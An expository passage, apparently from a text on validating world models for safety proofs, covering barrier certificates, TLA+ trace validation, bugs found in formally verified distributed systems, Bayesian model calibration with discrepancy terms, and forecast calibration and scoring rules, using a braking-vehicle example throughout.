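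Many models have adjustable parameters, so a defender can answer a failed prediction by proposing different values. Simulation can't rule out every value, because it tests one at a time and there are infinitely many. *Barrier Certificates for Nonlinear Model Validation* (Prajna, 2003) introduced a way to rule out a whole set of values with a single proof.

The proof needs a function B of the state x, the parameters p and the time t. For a model dx/dt = f(x, p), with a measurement at time t₁ and another at a later time t₂, B must satisfy two conditions:

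B(x₂, p, t₂) − B(x₁, p, t₁) > 0

(∂B/∂x) · f(x, p) + ∂B/∂t ≤ 0

The first condition requires B to be higher at x₂ than at x₁ for all allowed parameters and all states x₁ and x₂ that agree with the two measurements, given their errors. The second condition means that B never increases while the system follows the model. A trajectory through both measurements would have to raise B, so the model cannot reproduce the data with any of the allowed parameters. Prajna calls B a barrier certificate.

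The braking model can be refuted with a very simple function of speed and time. In the model, dv/dt = −a once the brakes are on, where a is at least 6 m/s². Suppose the speed is 20 m/s at first and 10 m/s two seconds later, each measured to within 0.5 m/s. Let B = v + 6t, where t is the time since the first measurement. B changes at the rate 6 − a, so it can never increase along a trajectory of the model. But B is at most 20.5 at the first measurement and at least 9.5 + 12 = 21.5 at the second, so no deceleration of 6 m/s² or more fits these data, even one that varies during the stop.

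For harder models nobody can guess B, so a computer searches for it among polynomials. Both conditions then require certain polynomials never to be negative. That is hard to check in general, but it is much easier to check whether a polynomial is a sum of squares, which can't be negative. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y². Standard optimisation software can search for B and these decompositions at the same time. Any certificate it finds conclusively refutes the model. If it finds none, the model may be right, or the certificate may need a polynomial of higher degree.

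Anderson and Papachristodoulou applied the method to a chemical reaction in which an enzyme turns one substance into another. They generated data from a full set of equations and used it to test a common simplification of them. The simplified model fitted the first data set well. For the second, they changed one reaction rate and raised the enzyme concentration from 3.5 to 4.5 nM. A single measurement of the product was then enough to refute the model for every value of its main rate parameter, V, between 13 and 15.

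The Duhem problem reappears here in a different form, because the certificate refutes only the combination of the equations and that range. In the simplified model, V is proportional to the amount of enzyme, so 29% more enzyme should raise the fitted value from 14.9 to about 19. The equations might not have been refuted if the range had been wider.

The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) credits Han and colleagues with a 2015 version of the method that scales to large collections of trajectories.

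### Checking the logs of running software

A world model for software often describes a group of computers that exchange messages over an unreliable network. Engineers commonly write such models in TLA⁺, a language in which a model consists of variables, the system's possible starting states and the steps it may take. A program called TLC searches the states the model can reach for one that violates a required property. This checks the design, but the code may not follow it.

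Trace validation compares the two. Engineers run the code, log what it does, and use TLC to look for a sequence of steps in the model that would explain the log. Logs are incomplete (a lost message, for example, may leave no entry), so many sequences may be compatible with one log. If T is the set of sequences compatible with the log and S the set that the model allows, the log passes if

T ∩ S ≠ ∅,

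that is, if at least one sequence belongs to both.

*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft used this method on the software behind its Azure Confidential Ledger service. In that software, several computers keep identical copies of a list of transactions. One of them, the leader, proposes new entries, and an entry is committed once a majority holds a copy. The protocol began as Raft, a well-known published design, but the team had modified it so much that they regarded it as an unproven algorithm.

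They added 15 logging statements to the code and ran it in a test program that could delay, reorder and lose messages. They found six serious bugs using trace validation, model checking and simulation, which explores random paths through the model.

| Bug in the code | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| While the group's membership was changing, votes for a leader were counted against the old and new groups combined, instead of each separately | 48 hours of exhaustive model checking |
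| A leader could commit entries from an earlier leader's term before adding one of its own | Comparison of the code with the model by hand; simulation later showed that the first repair was unsafe |
| A follower's rejection could make the leader commit too much | Trace validation, then simulation |
| A message could make a follower delete committed entries | Trace validation of existing tests |
| A follower could confirm entries without checking that they matched the leader's | Trace validation, during work on the deletion bug |
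| A computer leaving the group could stop responding too early and leave the rest permanently stuck | Simulation, after the team had modelled departures more faithfully |

The deletion bug shows how much a test's severity depends on what testers check. Existing tests had already been triggering the bug, but they passed because their checks were too weak to detect it. The same runs failed trace validation, which compares every logged step with the model. Ordinary use was an even weaker test for the vote-counting bug. The service was already in production, but its operators happened to add and remove computers one at a time, so the wrong count did no harm.

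When a log didn't match the model, the team had to work out which assumption was wrong, which is known as the Duhem problem. The logging could be faulty, the translation from log entries to model steps could be wrong, or the code and the model could really disagree. The team looked for the longest stretch of the log that matched the model and examined the first entry after it. Even when the disagreement was real, the fault could be in either the code or the model, and the team found safety violations that existed only in the model.

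The team confirmed the bug involving a follower's rejection in several steps. The leader keeps a number that records how much of its list each follower is known to share. A rejection left this number unchanged in the model but could lower it in the code. The team changed one line of the model to match the code, and simulation then found a sequence of 34 states that ended in a safety violation. They turned the sequence into a test of the real code, which failed in the same way.

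Setting this up took about two engineer-months, including improvements to TLC. One improvement made TLC follow one explanation as far as possible before trying another, which cut the time for one kind of log from about an hour to less than a second.

More recent work extends the method to programs that do several things at once, where operations overlap and a log may not show the order in which they took effect. *OmniLink* (Hackett, Wrench and colleagues, 2026) records when each operation began and ended, and searches for an order within those limits that the model allows. It found a previously unknown bug in a published data structure, the Balanced Augmented Tree, and the tree's authors confirmed the bug. But a log can pass because the model allows too much. For example, *OmniLink*'s model of a queue lets a request for several items return fewer without any reason, so a bug that returned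 too few would pass.

*Specula* (2026) presents an automated system that model-checks code and has found 249 bugs. The system reproduced every bug in the code itself, which rules out a faulty model as the explanation. Its developers had reported 89 of the bugs, and maintainers had confirmed 68. *Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (2026) applies trace checking to the audit events of Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines.

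Checking logs against a model does not prove that the code conforms to the model, because a log that passes is evidence about only one run. *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (2024) states that the method gives no formal guarantee of correctness, even if people have verified the model extensively.

### Bugs in systems with proofs

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep data consistent across several computers and whose code had machine-checked proofs. They read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, compared the systems with one another, and found 16 bugs.

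| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| The verified protocols | 0 |

The 11 bugs in the first row came from wrong assumptions about the systems' surroundings. Five were about communication, three about the disk, and three about limits on resources such as memory. Nine of the 11 could make a server crash or hang. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the other five bugs to mistaken assumptions about the specifications and tools.

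One of Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. When a duplicate of an old packet arrived, the server applied the old update again and overwrote a newer one. Verdi's recovery code deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Verdi also had a bug in code generated from its verified part. When one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function ran out of stack memory and crashed the server. The proof had not accounted for limited stack memory.

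These results support verification as well as testing. The team spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for errors in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right, but found none. By contrast, many of the known bugs they examined in mature unverified systems were protocol errors. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no bugs in its connecting code. The study covered only three research prototypes, however, and did not look for bugs in the operating systems or hardware beneath them.

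The bugs were also concentrated in the specifications, connecting code and auxiliary tools, which typically came to only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built tools that test the assumptions made there by duplicating packets, interrupting disk writes and returning false error messages. These tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A world model can be tested the same way, by listing its assumptions and trying to break each one. For the braking vehicle, that means testing it with worn tyres, on wet roads and with a slow sensor.

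### What an empty search is worth

When a search finds no errors, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find an error if one existed. Testers can estimate this by planting errors and counting how many the search detects. Abbas and colleagues did something close to this in one of their experiments. They made 15 altered versions of a benchmark system with 16 modes and searched for cases in which an altered version and the original were in different modes for more than half a second. They ran the search 20 times on each version, with up to 500 tests per run.

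For most versions, every run found a violation, often within a few tests, but for one version only 13 of the 20 runs did. An engineer who ran the search once on that version would have a 35% chance of finding nothing and wrongly concluding that the two systems agreed. Five independent runs would all miss the error about 0.5% of the time. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance of such an error should lower that to 26% after one empty run and to about 0.5% after five.

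No run found a violation in three other versions. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the changes they made in those versions can't cause one. They may be right, but the score was infinite for these versions, so it couldn't guide the optimiser. The 10,000 tests per version were in effect random, which makes them weaker evidence than 10,000 tests guided towards a failure.

Like any set of tests designed to push a system hard, an empty search also gives no failure rate for ordinary use.

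Planted errors can test a specification too. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer recognised duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification because the specification had never required each request to take effect exactly once. IronFleet's developers knew about this omission and did not consider it a bug. The team then built a tool that automatically disables parts of a program and checks whether verification then fails.

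Detection rates measured this way apply only to errors that resemble the planted ones. A tester who plants weak brakes and slow sensors learns how well the search finds those faults. If the search never varies how wet the road is, it has no chance of finding the braking model's error, so someone who thought that error 50% likely before the search should still think it 50% likely afterwards.

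## Wrong parameters and wrong structure

When engineers refute a model, the easiest repair is to change a parameter's value. If only that value was wrong, they can find the right one from a few measured stops. But if the model's structure is wrong, no parameter values will make it correct everywhere. Calibration still returns a best-fitting value, and a team that attributes the remaining discrepancy to a wrong parameter value can collect data for years without reducing it.

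### A braking constant that varies with speed

Suppose that on a dry road the brakes slow the vehicle by 8 − 0.1v m/s² at speed v, so they work less well at high speed. The team doesn't know this. Its model has a constant deceleration θ, which gives a braking distance of v²/2θ. (The distance covered before the brakes come on is extra.) The team makes all its test stops from 10 m/s and measures an average braking distance of 6.825 m, so

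θ = 10²/(2 × 6.825) = 7.33 m/s².

With this constant, the model predicts a braking distance of 61.4 m from 30 m/s. In reality, the vehicle travels v dv/(8 − 0.1v) while it loses a small amount of speed dv, and the total is

∫₀³⁰ v dv/(8 − 0.1v) = 76.0 m.

The prediction is 14.6 m too short. More stops from 10 m/s make the team more certain of the constant but don't improve the prediction. If single measurements have a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the standard error of the predicted 61.4 m is 0.36 m after 25 stops and 0.036 m after 2,500. The true distance is then about 40 standard errors from the prediction after 25 stops and about 400 after 2,500.

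Stops from 10 m/s don't reveal the problem either, because the constant fits them perfectly apart from noise. The problem shows up only when the team adds stops from 15 and 20 m/s. The least-squares fit to all three speeds gives a constant of 6.74 m/s². From 10 and 15 m/s, the vehicle then stops on average 0.6 m shorter than the model predicts, and from 20 m/s it stops 0.5 m longer. With 25 stops at each speed, noise can't explain differences this large. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term to a model when the errors left after calibration form a smooth or correlated pattern across the test conditions, as they do here.

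A model with a deceleration of the form a − bv would have no such pattern. The same stops would determine both a and b, and the model would predict 76.0 m from 30 m/s. But someone has to think of the right form first, which is easy in an invented example and much harder for a real machine.

### The Kennedy–O'Hagan equation

The standard way to calibrate a model without pretending that it is perfect comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*. They treat a measurement as the sum of three parts:

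y(x) = ρ · η(x, θ) + δ(x) + e.

- **y(x)** is the measurement under conditions x. For the vehicle, x is the speed at which braking starts and y the measured braking distance.
- **η(x, θ)** is the model's output under the same conditions with parameters θ, here x²/2θ.
- **ρ** is an unknown scale factor that multiplies the model's output.
- **δ(x)** is the discrepancy function, the systematic difference between reality and the scaled model. It depends on the conditions but not on chance.
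- **e** is measurement noise, which varies from one test to the next and averages zero.

Many later papers set ρ to 1. Tuo and Wu (2015) point out in *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* that this loses little, because ρ can be treated as another model parameter. In the braking model, ρ would be redundant anyway, since doubling both ρ and θ leaves every prediction unchanged.

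In this Bayesian method, the analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs held before the tests, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. The prior for a number such as θ is an ordinary distribution, but δ is a whole function, so Kennedy and O'Hagan use a Gaussian process as its prior. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution and values at nearby points are similar. Its settings determine how large the function tends to be and how quickly it can change. Its mean is usually zero, so before seeing data the analyst considers the model as likely to predict too high as too low.

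If the model is a slow computer simulation, the analyst also needs a surrogate, a fast statistical approximation fitted to a limited number of runs. This introduces an error between the surrogate and the simulation, in addition to the one between the simulation and reality.

### Many explanations for the same data

The equation describes the situation well, but the data cannot determine both θ and δ. Even if the team had perfect measurements of braking distance from every speed, the values in each row of the following table would fit them exactly.

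| Constant θ | Correction at 10 m/s | Correction at 20 m/s | Correction at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | −1.5 m | −3.2 m | +1.0 m |
| 7.33 m/s² | 0.0 m | +2.8 m | +14.6 m |
| 8 m/s² | +0.6 m | +5.1 m | +19.8 m |

For any θ, the analyst can set δ(x) to the difference between reality and the model's output, so the model's output plus δ(x) matches reality exactly. Statisticians call such parameters non-identifiable. O'Hagan, one of the method's inventors, writes in *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (2015) that unlimited observations would reveal the true function within the tested range, but θ could still in principle be anything.

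A Bayesian analysis does return an answer, because the prior makes some rows more probable than others. If a Gaussian process prior gives higher probability to small, slowly changing functions, it will also make values of θ that leave a correction of that kind more probable. Tuo and Wu studied a simplified version of the method, with noise-free measurements and no prior on θ. They proved that as the tests fill the whole range, the estimate need not approach the value of θ with the smallest average squared error. Tuo (2017), in *Adjustments to Computer Models via Projected Kernel Calibration*, adds that the estimate's limit depends on the choice of prior. A prior's influence ordinarily shrinks as data accumulate, but here it can be permanent.

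The "right" value of θ depends on what θ represents. *Learning model discrepancy* (Gardner, Rogers and colleagues, 2020) defines discrepancy as the mismatch that remains when a model has its true parameter values. In the braking example, 8 m/s² has a physical meaning, since it is the deceleration just before the vehicle comes to rest. But the constant that best predicts distances is different and changes with the range of speeds. O'Hagan therefore distinguishes physical parameters, whose true values people want to know, from tuning parameters, which exist only to make the model fit. A team that estimates θ by tuning and calls it "the deceleration of the brakes" has mistaken a tuning parameter for a physical one.

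### The simple machine

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan examined the problem in 2014 with an example small enough to see through, in *Learning about physical parameters*. A machine turns effort x into work. The model says that work is βx, where β is the machine's efficiency. In reality some work goes to friction, and the output is

0.65x/(1 + 0.05x).

The true β is 0.65, the efficiency at very low effort. The curve bends so little that it takes a lot of data to detect the bend. O'Hagan gives the results of fitting β by ordinary regression with no discrepancy term. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation.

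| Range of effort tested | 11 observations | 31 observations | 91 observations | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 ± 0.023 | 0.529 ± 0.011 | 0.528 ± 0.007 | 0.529 |

In the bottom row, the estimate from 91 observations is 17 standard deviations below the true value. The only estimate close to 0.65 is close by chance, since with more data from the same range it would approach 0.605. Estimates from different ranges also approach different values as data are added. If a supposedly physical constant changes with the range of the tests, the model's structure is probably wrong.

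When Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan added a discrepancy term with a standard Gaussian process, the posterior for β became much broader and no longer narrowed around a wrong value, but it still missed 0.65. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, report average estimates with this method of 0.535 from 31 observations and 0.533 from 61, for efforts between 0.2 and 4. Plain least squares would tend towards 0.566 over that range, so the discrepancy term made the central estimate worse but the stated uncertainty more realistic.

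A second example in O'Hagan's slides is closer to what a safety engineer would worry about. An object in a hot medium heats up and then cools as the medium cools. The model has roughly the right shape but the wrong formula for the cooling. When fitted without a discrepancy term to 91 observations from the first unit of time, the model predicts a peak temperature of 19.4 ± 1.6 at time 5.0. The real peak is 12.2, at time 2.2. Fitting it to observations from time 0.4 to 4, which include the peak, lowers the predicted peak temperature to 11.85 ± 0.08, which is close, though still four standard deviations off. But the estimate of the initial heating rate, whose true value is 10, gets worse, going from 10.6 to 12.8.

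### What each remedy assumes

Data alone can't separate parameters from discrepancy, so every remedy has to draw on something besides the data. In *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors*, Woody, Ghaffari and Hund (2019) find that all the calibration methods they discuss require the analyst to assume something about the form of the discrepancy in order to estimate the parameters accurately.

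The most direct remedy is to include in the analysis what is known about the model's error. In the simple machine, friction causes no loss of work at zero effort, hardly any at very low effort, and more as effort rises. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan expressed this as four conditions on δ: its value and slope are zero at x = 0, and its slope is negative at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. With these conditions, the average estimate in Li and Xiong's comparison rises to 0.641. For the vehicle, an engineer who knows that brakes lose force at high speed could require δ to be positive and increasing, which would rule out 6 m/s² in the table of explanations. But the engineer has to know this already. Li and Xiong object that quantitative conditions on a discrepancy's slope are hard to obtain, and a wrong condition would bias the estimate just as the standard prior does.

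Tuo and Wu change the question instead. Their L2 calibration defines the right θ as the value that minimises the average squared difference between model and reality over the range of conditions:

θ* = the θ that minimises ∫ (ζ(x) − η(x, θ))² dx,

where ζ(x) is the real system's noise-free response. The analyst first estimates ζ by drawing a smooth curve through the measurements, without using the model, and then chooses the θ whose output lies closest to that curve. This θ* is identifiable as long as only one value attains the minimum, and the estimate approaches it as data accumulate. It is a sensible target for a tuning parameter, but it can be far from a physical value. In one of Li and Xiong's examples, a model of a falling ball leaves out air resistance. Gravity in the example is exactly 10 m/s², and L2 calibration puts it at 7.41.

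L2 calibration is also weak for a safety proof because a small average error can hide a large error at one end of the range. If every starting speed up to 30 m/s counts equally, the best constant for the braking vehicle is 6.27 m/s², and the model still underestimates the braking distance from 30 m/s by 4.2 m. Tuo and Wu note that their framework also works with other measures of the distance between model and reality. A safety engineer would want one that gives more weight to dangerous conditions or uses only the largest error.

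Plumlee's proposal of 2017, which Woody and colleagues summarise, keeps the Gaussian process but restricts it. The discrepancy must be orthogonal to the model's gradient, that is,

∫ δ(x) · ∂η(x, θ)/∂θ dx = 0.

The gradient ∂η/∂θ describes how the output changes with a small adjustment to θ. The condition therefore removes from δ any part that such an adjustment could have produced and leaves that part to θ. The same equation holds at θ*, because the derivative of the average squared error is zero at its minimum, so the two approaches aim at the same value. The restricted process also provides a usable statement of uncertainty. L2 calibration by itself returns a single number, and Tuo considers the large-sample formulas for its uncertainty too rough for the small number of physical tests most teams can afford. His own method, projected kernel calibration, builds the same condition into the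 Gaussian process and has a Bayesian version.

A prior that requires orthogonality can exclude the true physical value of a parameter. In the simple machine the gradient is x, so the condition is ∫ xδ(x) dx = 0, and δ must be positive at some efforts if it is negative at others. Friction never adds work, so at the true value, β = 0.65, the real discrepancy is negative at every effort above zero, which violates the condition.

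Li and Xiong suggest relying on weaker prior knowledge. They split the total error into a part due to the model's simplifications and a part due to a wrong θ, and require the analyst to state only the average of the first part over some range. The table compares the results for the simple machine, where the true θ is 0.65.

| Method | What the analyst assumes | Value of β |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Kennedy–O'Hagan | The discrepancy is smooth and averages zero | 0.535 |
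| L2 calibration, orthogonal discrepancy | The right value is the one with the smallest average squared error | 0.566 |
| Li and Xiong | The model's own error averages zero over the whole range | 0.574 |
| Li and Xiong | It averages zero at efforts below 1 | 0.629 |
| Kennedy–O'Hagan with conditions on δ | There is no loss at zero effort, and losses then grow | 0.641 |

The L2 figure is the method's target value, while the others are averages over simulated data sets with 31 observations. Li and Xiong also recover 0.650 exactly, but only by specifying the correct average error, which they calculated from the known truth. The estimates get closer to 0.65 as the assumptions better match the facts about friction, and no method in the table reaches 0.65 through better statistics alone.

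A team can also measure more than one kind of output. According to *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (2018), Arendt and colleagues showed in 2012 that analysing several of a model's outputs jointly makes its parameters easier to identify. Adjusting θ changes all the outputs in a fixed proportion, so a discrepancy that looks like a wrong θ in one output may not look like one in another. With an accelerometer on board, even the stops from 10 m/s reveal the braking model's error, because the deceleration rises from 7 m/s² at the start of each stop to 8 m/s² at the end. This method assumes that the same θ governs every output and that the discrepancies across the outputs don't happen to match the effect of changing θ.

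New experiments depend least on opinion. A single stop from 30 m/s reveals the 14.6 m error under any prior. A separate experiment can also measure the parameter itself, for example the braking force at walking pace on a test rig, which leaves only δ to be estimated from the road tests. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* describes a workflow for combining several types of experiment. This assumes that the parameter represents the same quantity in each experiment, which is false if the rig's brakes are cold and the vehicle's are hot.

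Woody and colleagues leave out δ. The analyst chooses a loss function, which scores how badly the model fits with each θ, and uses that score to update the prior on θ. The result, called a Gibbs posterior, has a clearly defined target and avoids some difficult computation. The method decides how much weight to give the data relative to the prior by simulating data under assumed forms of discrepancy, so those assumptions affect how much uncertainty the analyst reports.

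### Between the tested points and beyond them

The method predicts much better than it estimates parameters, at least inside the tested range. For a given θ, its prediction under new conditions x is

η(x, θ) + Σ wᵢ(x) · (yᵢ − η(xᵢ, θ)).

The second term is a weighted sum of the model's errors in the tests, with the most weight on tests under conditions close to x. If θ is wrong, the model's output is wrong at x, but it is wrong by a similar amount in nearby tests, so the correction cancels most of the error. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) proves for a common family of Gaussian processes that the prediction approaches the truth as the tests fill the range. The proof bounds the error for every allowed θ at once, so the result holds whichever θ the calibration picks.

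For a vehicle braking from 17 m/s, a model with a constant deceleration of 6.74 m/s² predicts a braking distance of 21.4 m, and the true distance is 21.1 m. A simple correction, linearly interpolated between the model's errors at 15 and 20 m/s, brings the prediction to within 0.2 m of the true distance.

Far from the tests, all the weights fall to zero, so the correction disappears and the prediction is again the model's own output. At 30 m/s that is 66.8 m, which is 9.2 m too short. The stated uncertainty grows, but only to the size of discrepancy the analyst considers typical, and the largest average error in the tests was 0.6 m. O'Hagan warns that intervals outside the range of the data are wide and may still not be wide enough.

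Finding the true physical parameter would not solve this. With θ at 8 m/s², the correct value at low speed, the uncorrected model predicts 56.3 m from 30 m/s, which is worse than the prediction from any of the fitted constants. The simple machine produces 3.0 units of work at an effort of 6, but the model predicts 3.4 with the β that best fits efforts up to 4, and 3.9 with the true β. The fitted constants do better because they partly make up for the missing physics, while δ has to account for the whole gap when the constant is true. Predicting beyond the data requires knowing how the discrepancy behaves there, which O'Hagan calls a serious challenge.

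One answer is to put the correction inside the model. The lecture slides *Model Discrepancy* advise engineers to separate the components they trust, such as conservation laws, from those they don't, and to place the uncertainty in the second group. In the braking model, the team can trust that distance is speed added up over time, but the constant deceleration is doubtful. The team can replace that constant with an unknown function of speed. Accelerometer data from braking at 10 m/s show that the function falls by 0.1 m/s² for each extra m/s, and extending the line to 30 m/s gives the correct stopping distance of 76.0 m. The extension is still a guess about untested speeds, but brake engineers can evaluate a guess about deceleration much more easily than a correction to the final distance.

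Researchers have not found a general solution to this problem. In *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026) report that the Kennedy–O'Hagan approach is still widely considered the gold standard for prediction within the tested range. They see serious drawbacks in using it to estimate the parameters themselves, and state that the prior must constrain either θ or δ well. In their demonstration, they calibrate 11 parameters of a model of tin under extreme pressure, using data from Sandia National Laboratories' Z machine, and assume no discrepancy. The calibrated model follows the measured curve reasonably well. The assumption is a fair simplification for illustrating a workflow, but the good fit doesn't show that the parameters are right, because the simple machine also fitted its data well with the wrong β.

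### Correcting the model that the verifier uses

Suppose the team's statisticians predict stops accurately with a constant of 6.74 m/s² and a learned δ, but the formal proof uses only the formula v²/2θ. The proof then concerns a model that the team already knows predicts stops 0.5 m too short at 20 m/s, and the evidence for the corrected model doesn't support that proof. The team has to either include δ in the verified model or bound its size and add the bound to the safety margin.

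Putting δ into the verified model makes the mathematics harder, since a formula that fitted on one line now has a term for every test. A Gaussian process gives the correction at each speed a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, so a verifier that checks every possible behaviour would have to allow for an arbitrarily long stop. The team can cut the distribution off and carry the remaining probability into the guarantee, but that probability is only as reliable as the prior. Because the correction fades beyond the tested speeds, the proof should cover only those speeds, and the vehicle needs a limiter to keep it within them.

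Limits are simpler to use than probabilities, and *Representing Model Discrepancy in Bound-to-Bound Data Collaboration* (2019) develops a version of calibration based on them. Each measurement, with its error limits, becomes a constraint on the parameters, and the constraints include a deterministic discrepancy function alongside the model's output. This suits a nondeterministic world model, which also consists of limits. The uncertainty sets described earlier, which widen until they cover every test, absorb structural error in a similar way. Neither method can give a bound for unmeasured conditions without an assumption about how fast the discrepancy can grow.

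With such an assumption, the braking vehicle can have a proof at 30 m/s even though the team has tested it only from 10 m/s. Say that brake engineers can defend the claim that deceleration falls by at most 0.15 m/s² for each extra m/s. The accelerometer recorded 7 m/s² at 10 m/s, so at 30 m/s the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s², and the braking distance is at most

6.8 + ∫₁₀³⁰ v dv/(8.5 − 0.15v) = 84.9 m.

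That is about 9 m more than the vehicle needs, and the excess comes from not having tested at 30 m/s. The original assumption of at least 6 m/s² would have allowed only 75 m, which is 1.0 m less than the vehicle needs at 30 m/s on a dry road with nothing broken. On these brakes, that assumption holds only up to 20 m/s, the speed in the original proof.

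## Checking the probabilities in a stochastic model

To test a probability, a team has to count events over many stops. Suppose a model gives weak braking a probability of one in 10,000 per stop, but the true rate is one in 500. In 1,000 stops, the team can expect to see weak braking about twice, while the model predicts an average of 0.1 times. If the model were right, only 0.5% of 1,000-stop tests would include two or more cases, so a count of two is good evidence against it.

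Most stochastic models predict whole distributions. For a stop from 20 m/s, a model might give a normal distribution of stopping distances with a mean of 38 m and a standard deviation of 2 m. Each stop produces only one distance, so testers need a way to judge the distribution from many stops.

### Calibration and sharpness

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, distinguish two qualities of a probabilistic forecast. Calibration here means statistical agreement between the forecasts and the outcomes, not the fitting of parameters discussed in the previous section. Sharpness is how concentrated the predicted distributions are, which depends on the forecasts alone. If two models are both calibrated, one that predicts 38 m give or take 2 m is more useful than one that predicts 38 m give or take 6 m. Gneiting et al. recommend the sharpest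 forecasts that are still calibrated.

The standard check of calibration is the probability integral transform, or PIT. For each stop, testers compute F(x), the probability that the model gave to a distance no longer than the measured distance x. A stop of 40 m is one standard deviation above the mean, so its PIT value is 0.84. If the model is right, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because

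P(F(X) ≤ p) = P(X ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = p.

This works even if the model predicts a different distribution for every stop. Testers sort the values into 10 or 20 bins and check the shape of the histogram. A U shape often means the predicted distributions are too narrow, a hump that they are too wide, and a slope that they are biased.

A distribution that is too narrow is the most dangerous of these faults for the braking vehicle. If the real standard deviation is 4 m, the two outermost of ten bins hold 52% of the stops instead of the expected 20%. With an obstacle at 45 m, the modelled chance of a crash is 0.02%, but the true chance is 4%.

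For events that either happen or don't, testers use a reliability diagram. They group the model's forecasts by stated probability and plot how often the event happened in each group against that probability. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the model overstates the probability. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote an example from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' ten-year forecasts about markets and world politics. Optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time.

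### Scoring rules

A calibrated forecast can still contain very little information. Suppose it rains every second day. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% before each dry day and 90% before each wet one. The second forecaster is miscalibrated, since it never rains after the 10% forecasts and always rains after the 90% ones. But the second forecaster's predictions are far more useful because they distinguish wet days from dry ones.

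A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasting the true distribution minimises the expected penalty, so that nobody can expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging. The oldest proper rule is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). It splits into a penalty for miscalibration and a penalty called refinement, which measures how poorly the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. The first forecaster scores 0 for miscalibration and 0.25 for refinement, and the second scores 0.01 and 0. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) show that every proper scoring rule splits in this way. They also prove that forecasts calibrated by the Brier score are calibrated under every bounded proper rule, although which of two calibrated forecasters scores better can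 depend on the rule.

Two proper rules are common for continuous quantities such as stopping distance. The logarithmic score uses the predicted density f at the measured value x:

log score = −ln f(x).

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, uses the whole cumulative distribution F:

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy = E|X − x| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where 1{y ≥ x} is 1 if y is at least x and 0 otherwise, and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The second form is convenient for simulators, which produce samples instead of formulas. CRPS has the same unit as the measurement, and for a forecast of a single number it is just the absolute error.

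The log score penalizes surprising outcomes more sharply than the CRPS does. Under the model with a mean of 38 m and a standard deviation of 2 m, a stop of 46 m has a log score of 9.6 and a CRPS of 6.9 m. For a stop of 50 m, the log score roughly doubles to 19.6, while the CRPS rises only to 10.9 m. The log score is infinite if the model gave the outcome zero probability. Gneiting and colleagues rank forecasts by CRPS because it is more robust, but a safety analyst may want a score that heavily penalizes a model when an outcome it almost ruled out occurs.

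Foster and Vohra point out that the best achievable log score depends on how random the real process is, which testers don't know in advance. A low score on its own therefore doesn't validate a model. Scores are good for comparing two models on the same data, and they show which is less informative even when both are calibrated.

A posterior predictive check lets testers choose which faults to look for. They draw parameter values from the posterior, simulate complete new test campaigns, and compare some feature of the real campaign with the same feature of the simulated ones. The feature might be the longest stop or the number of weak stops in a row. If the real campaign had four weak stops in a row and hardly any simulated campaign has more than one, the model leaves out whatever causes weak stops to cluster. The check is less likely to reveal a fault if the testers fitted the model to the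 same data, and it cannot reveal faults that leave the chosen feature unchanged.

### Four forecasters with flat histograms

Gneiting and colleagues built an example in which PIT histograms fail to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Each day, nature draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1). The day's outcome then comes from N(μ, 1). Think of μ as the current state of the atmosphere, which a good forecaster can observe. Four forecasters make predictions on 10,000 days:

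- The ideal forecaster knows μ and predicts N(μ, 1).
- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and predicts N(0, 2) every day, which is the correct distribution of outcomes over all days together.
- The unfocused forecaster knows μ but predicts an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and either N(μ + 1, 1) or N(μ − 1, 1), with a coin toss deciding which.
- Hamill's forecaster, based on an example that Hamill published in 2001, picks at random between N(μ + ½, 1), N(μ − ½, 1) and N(μ, 1.69).

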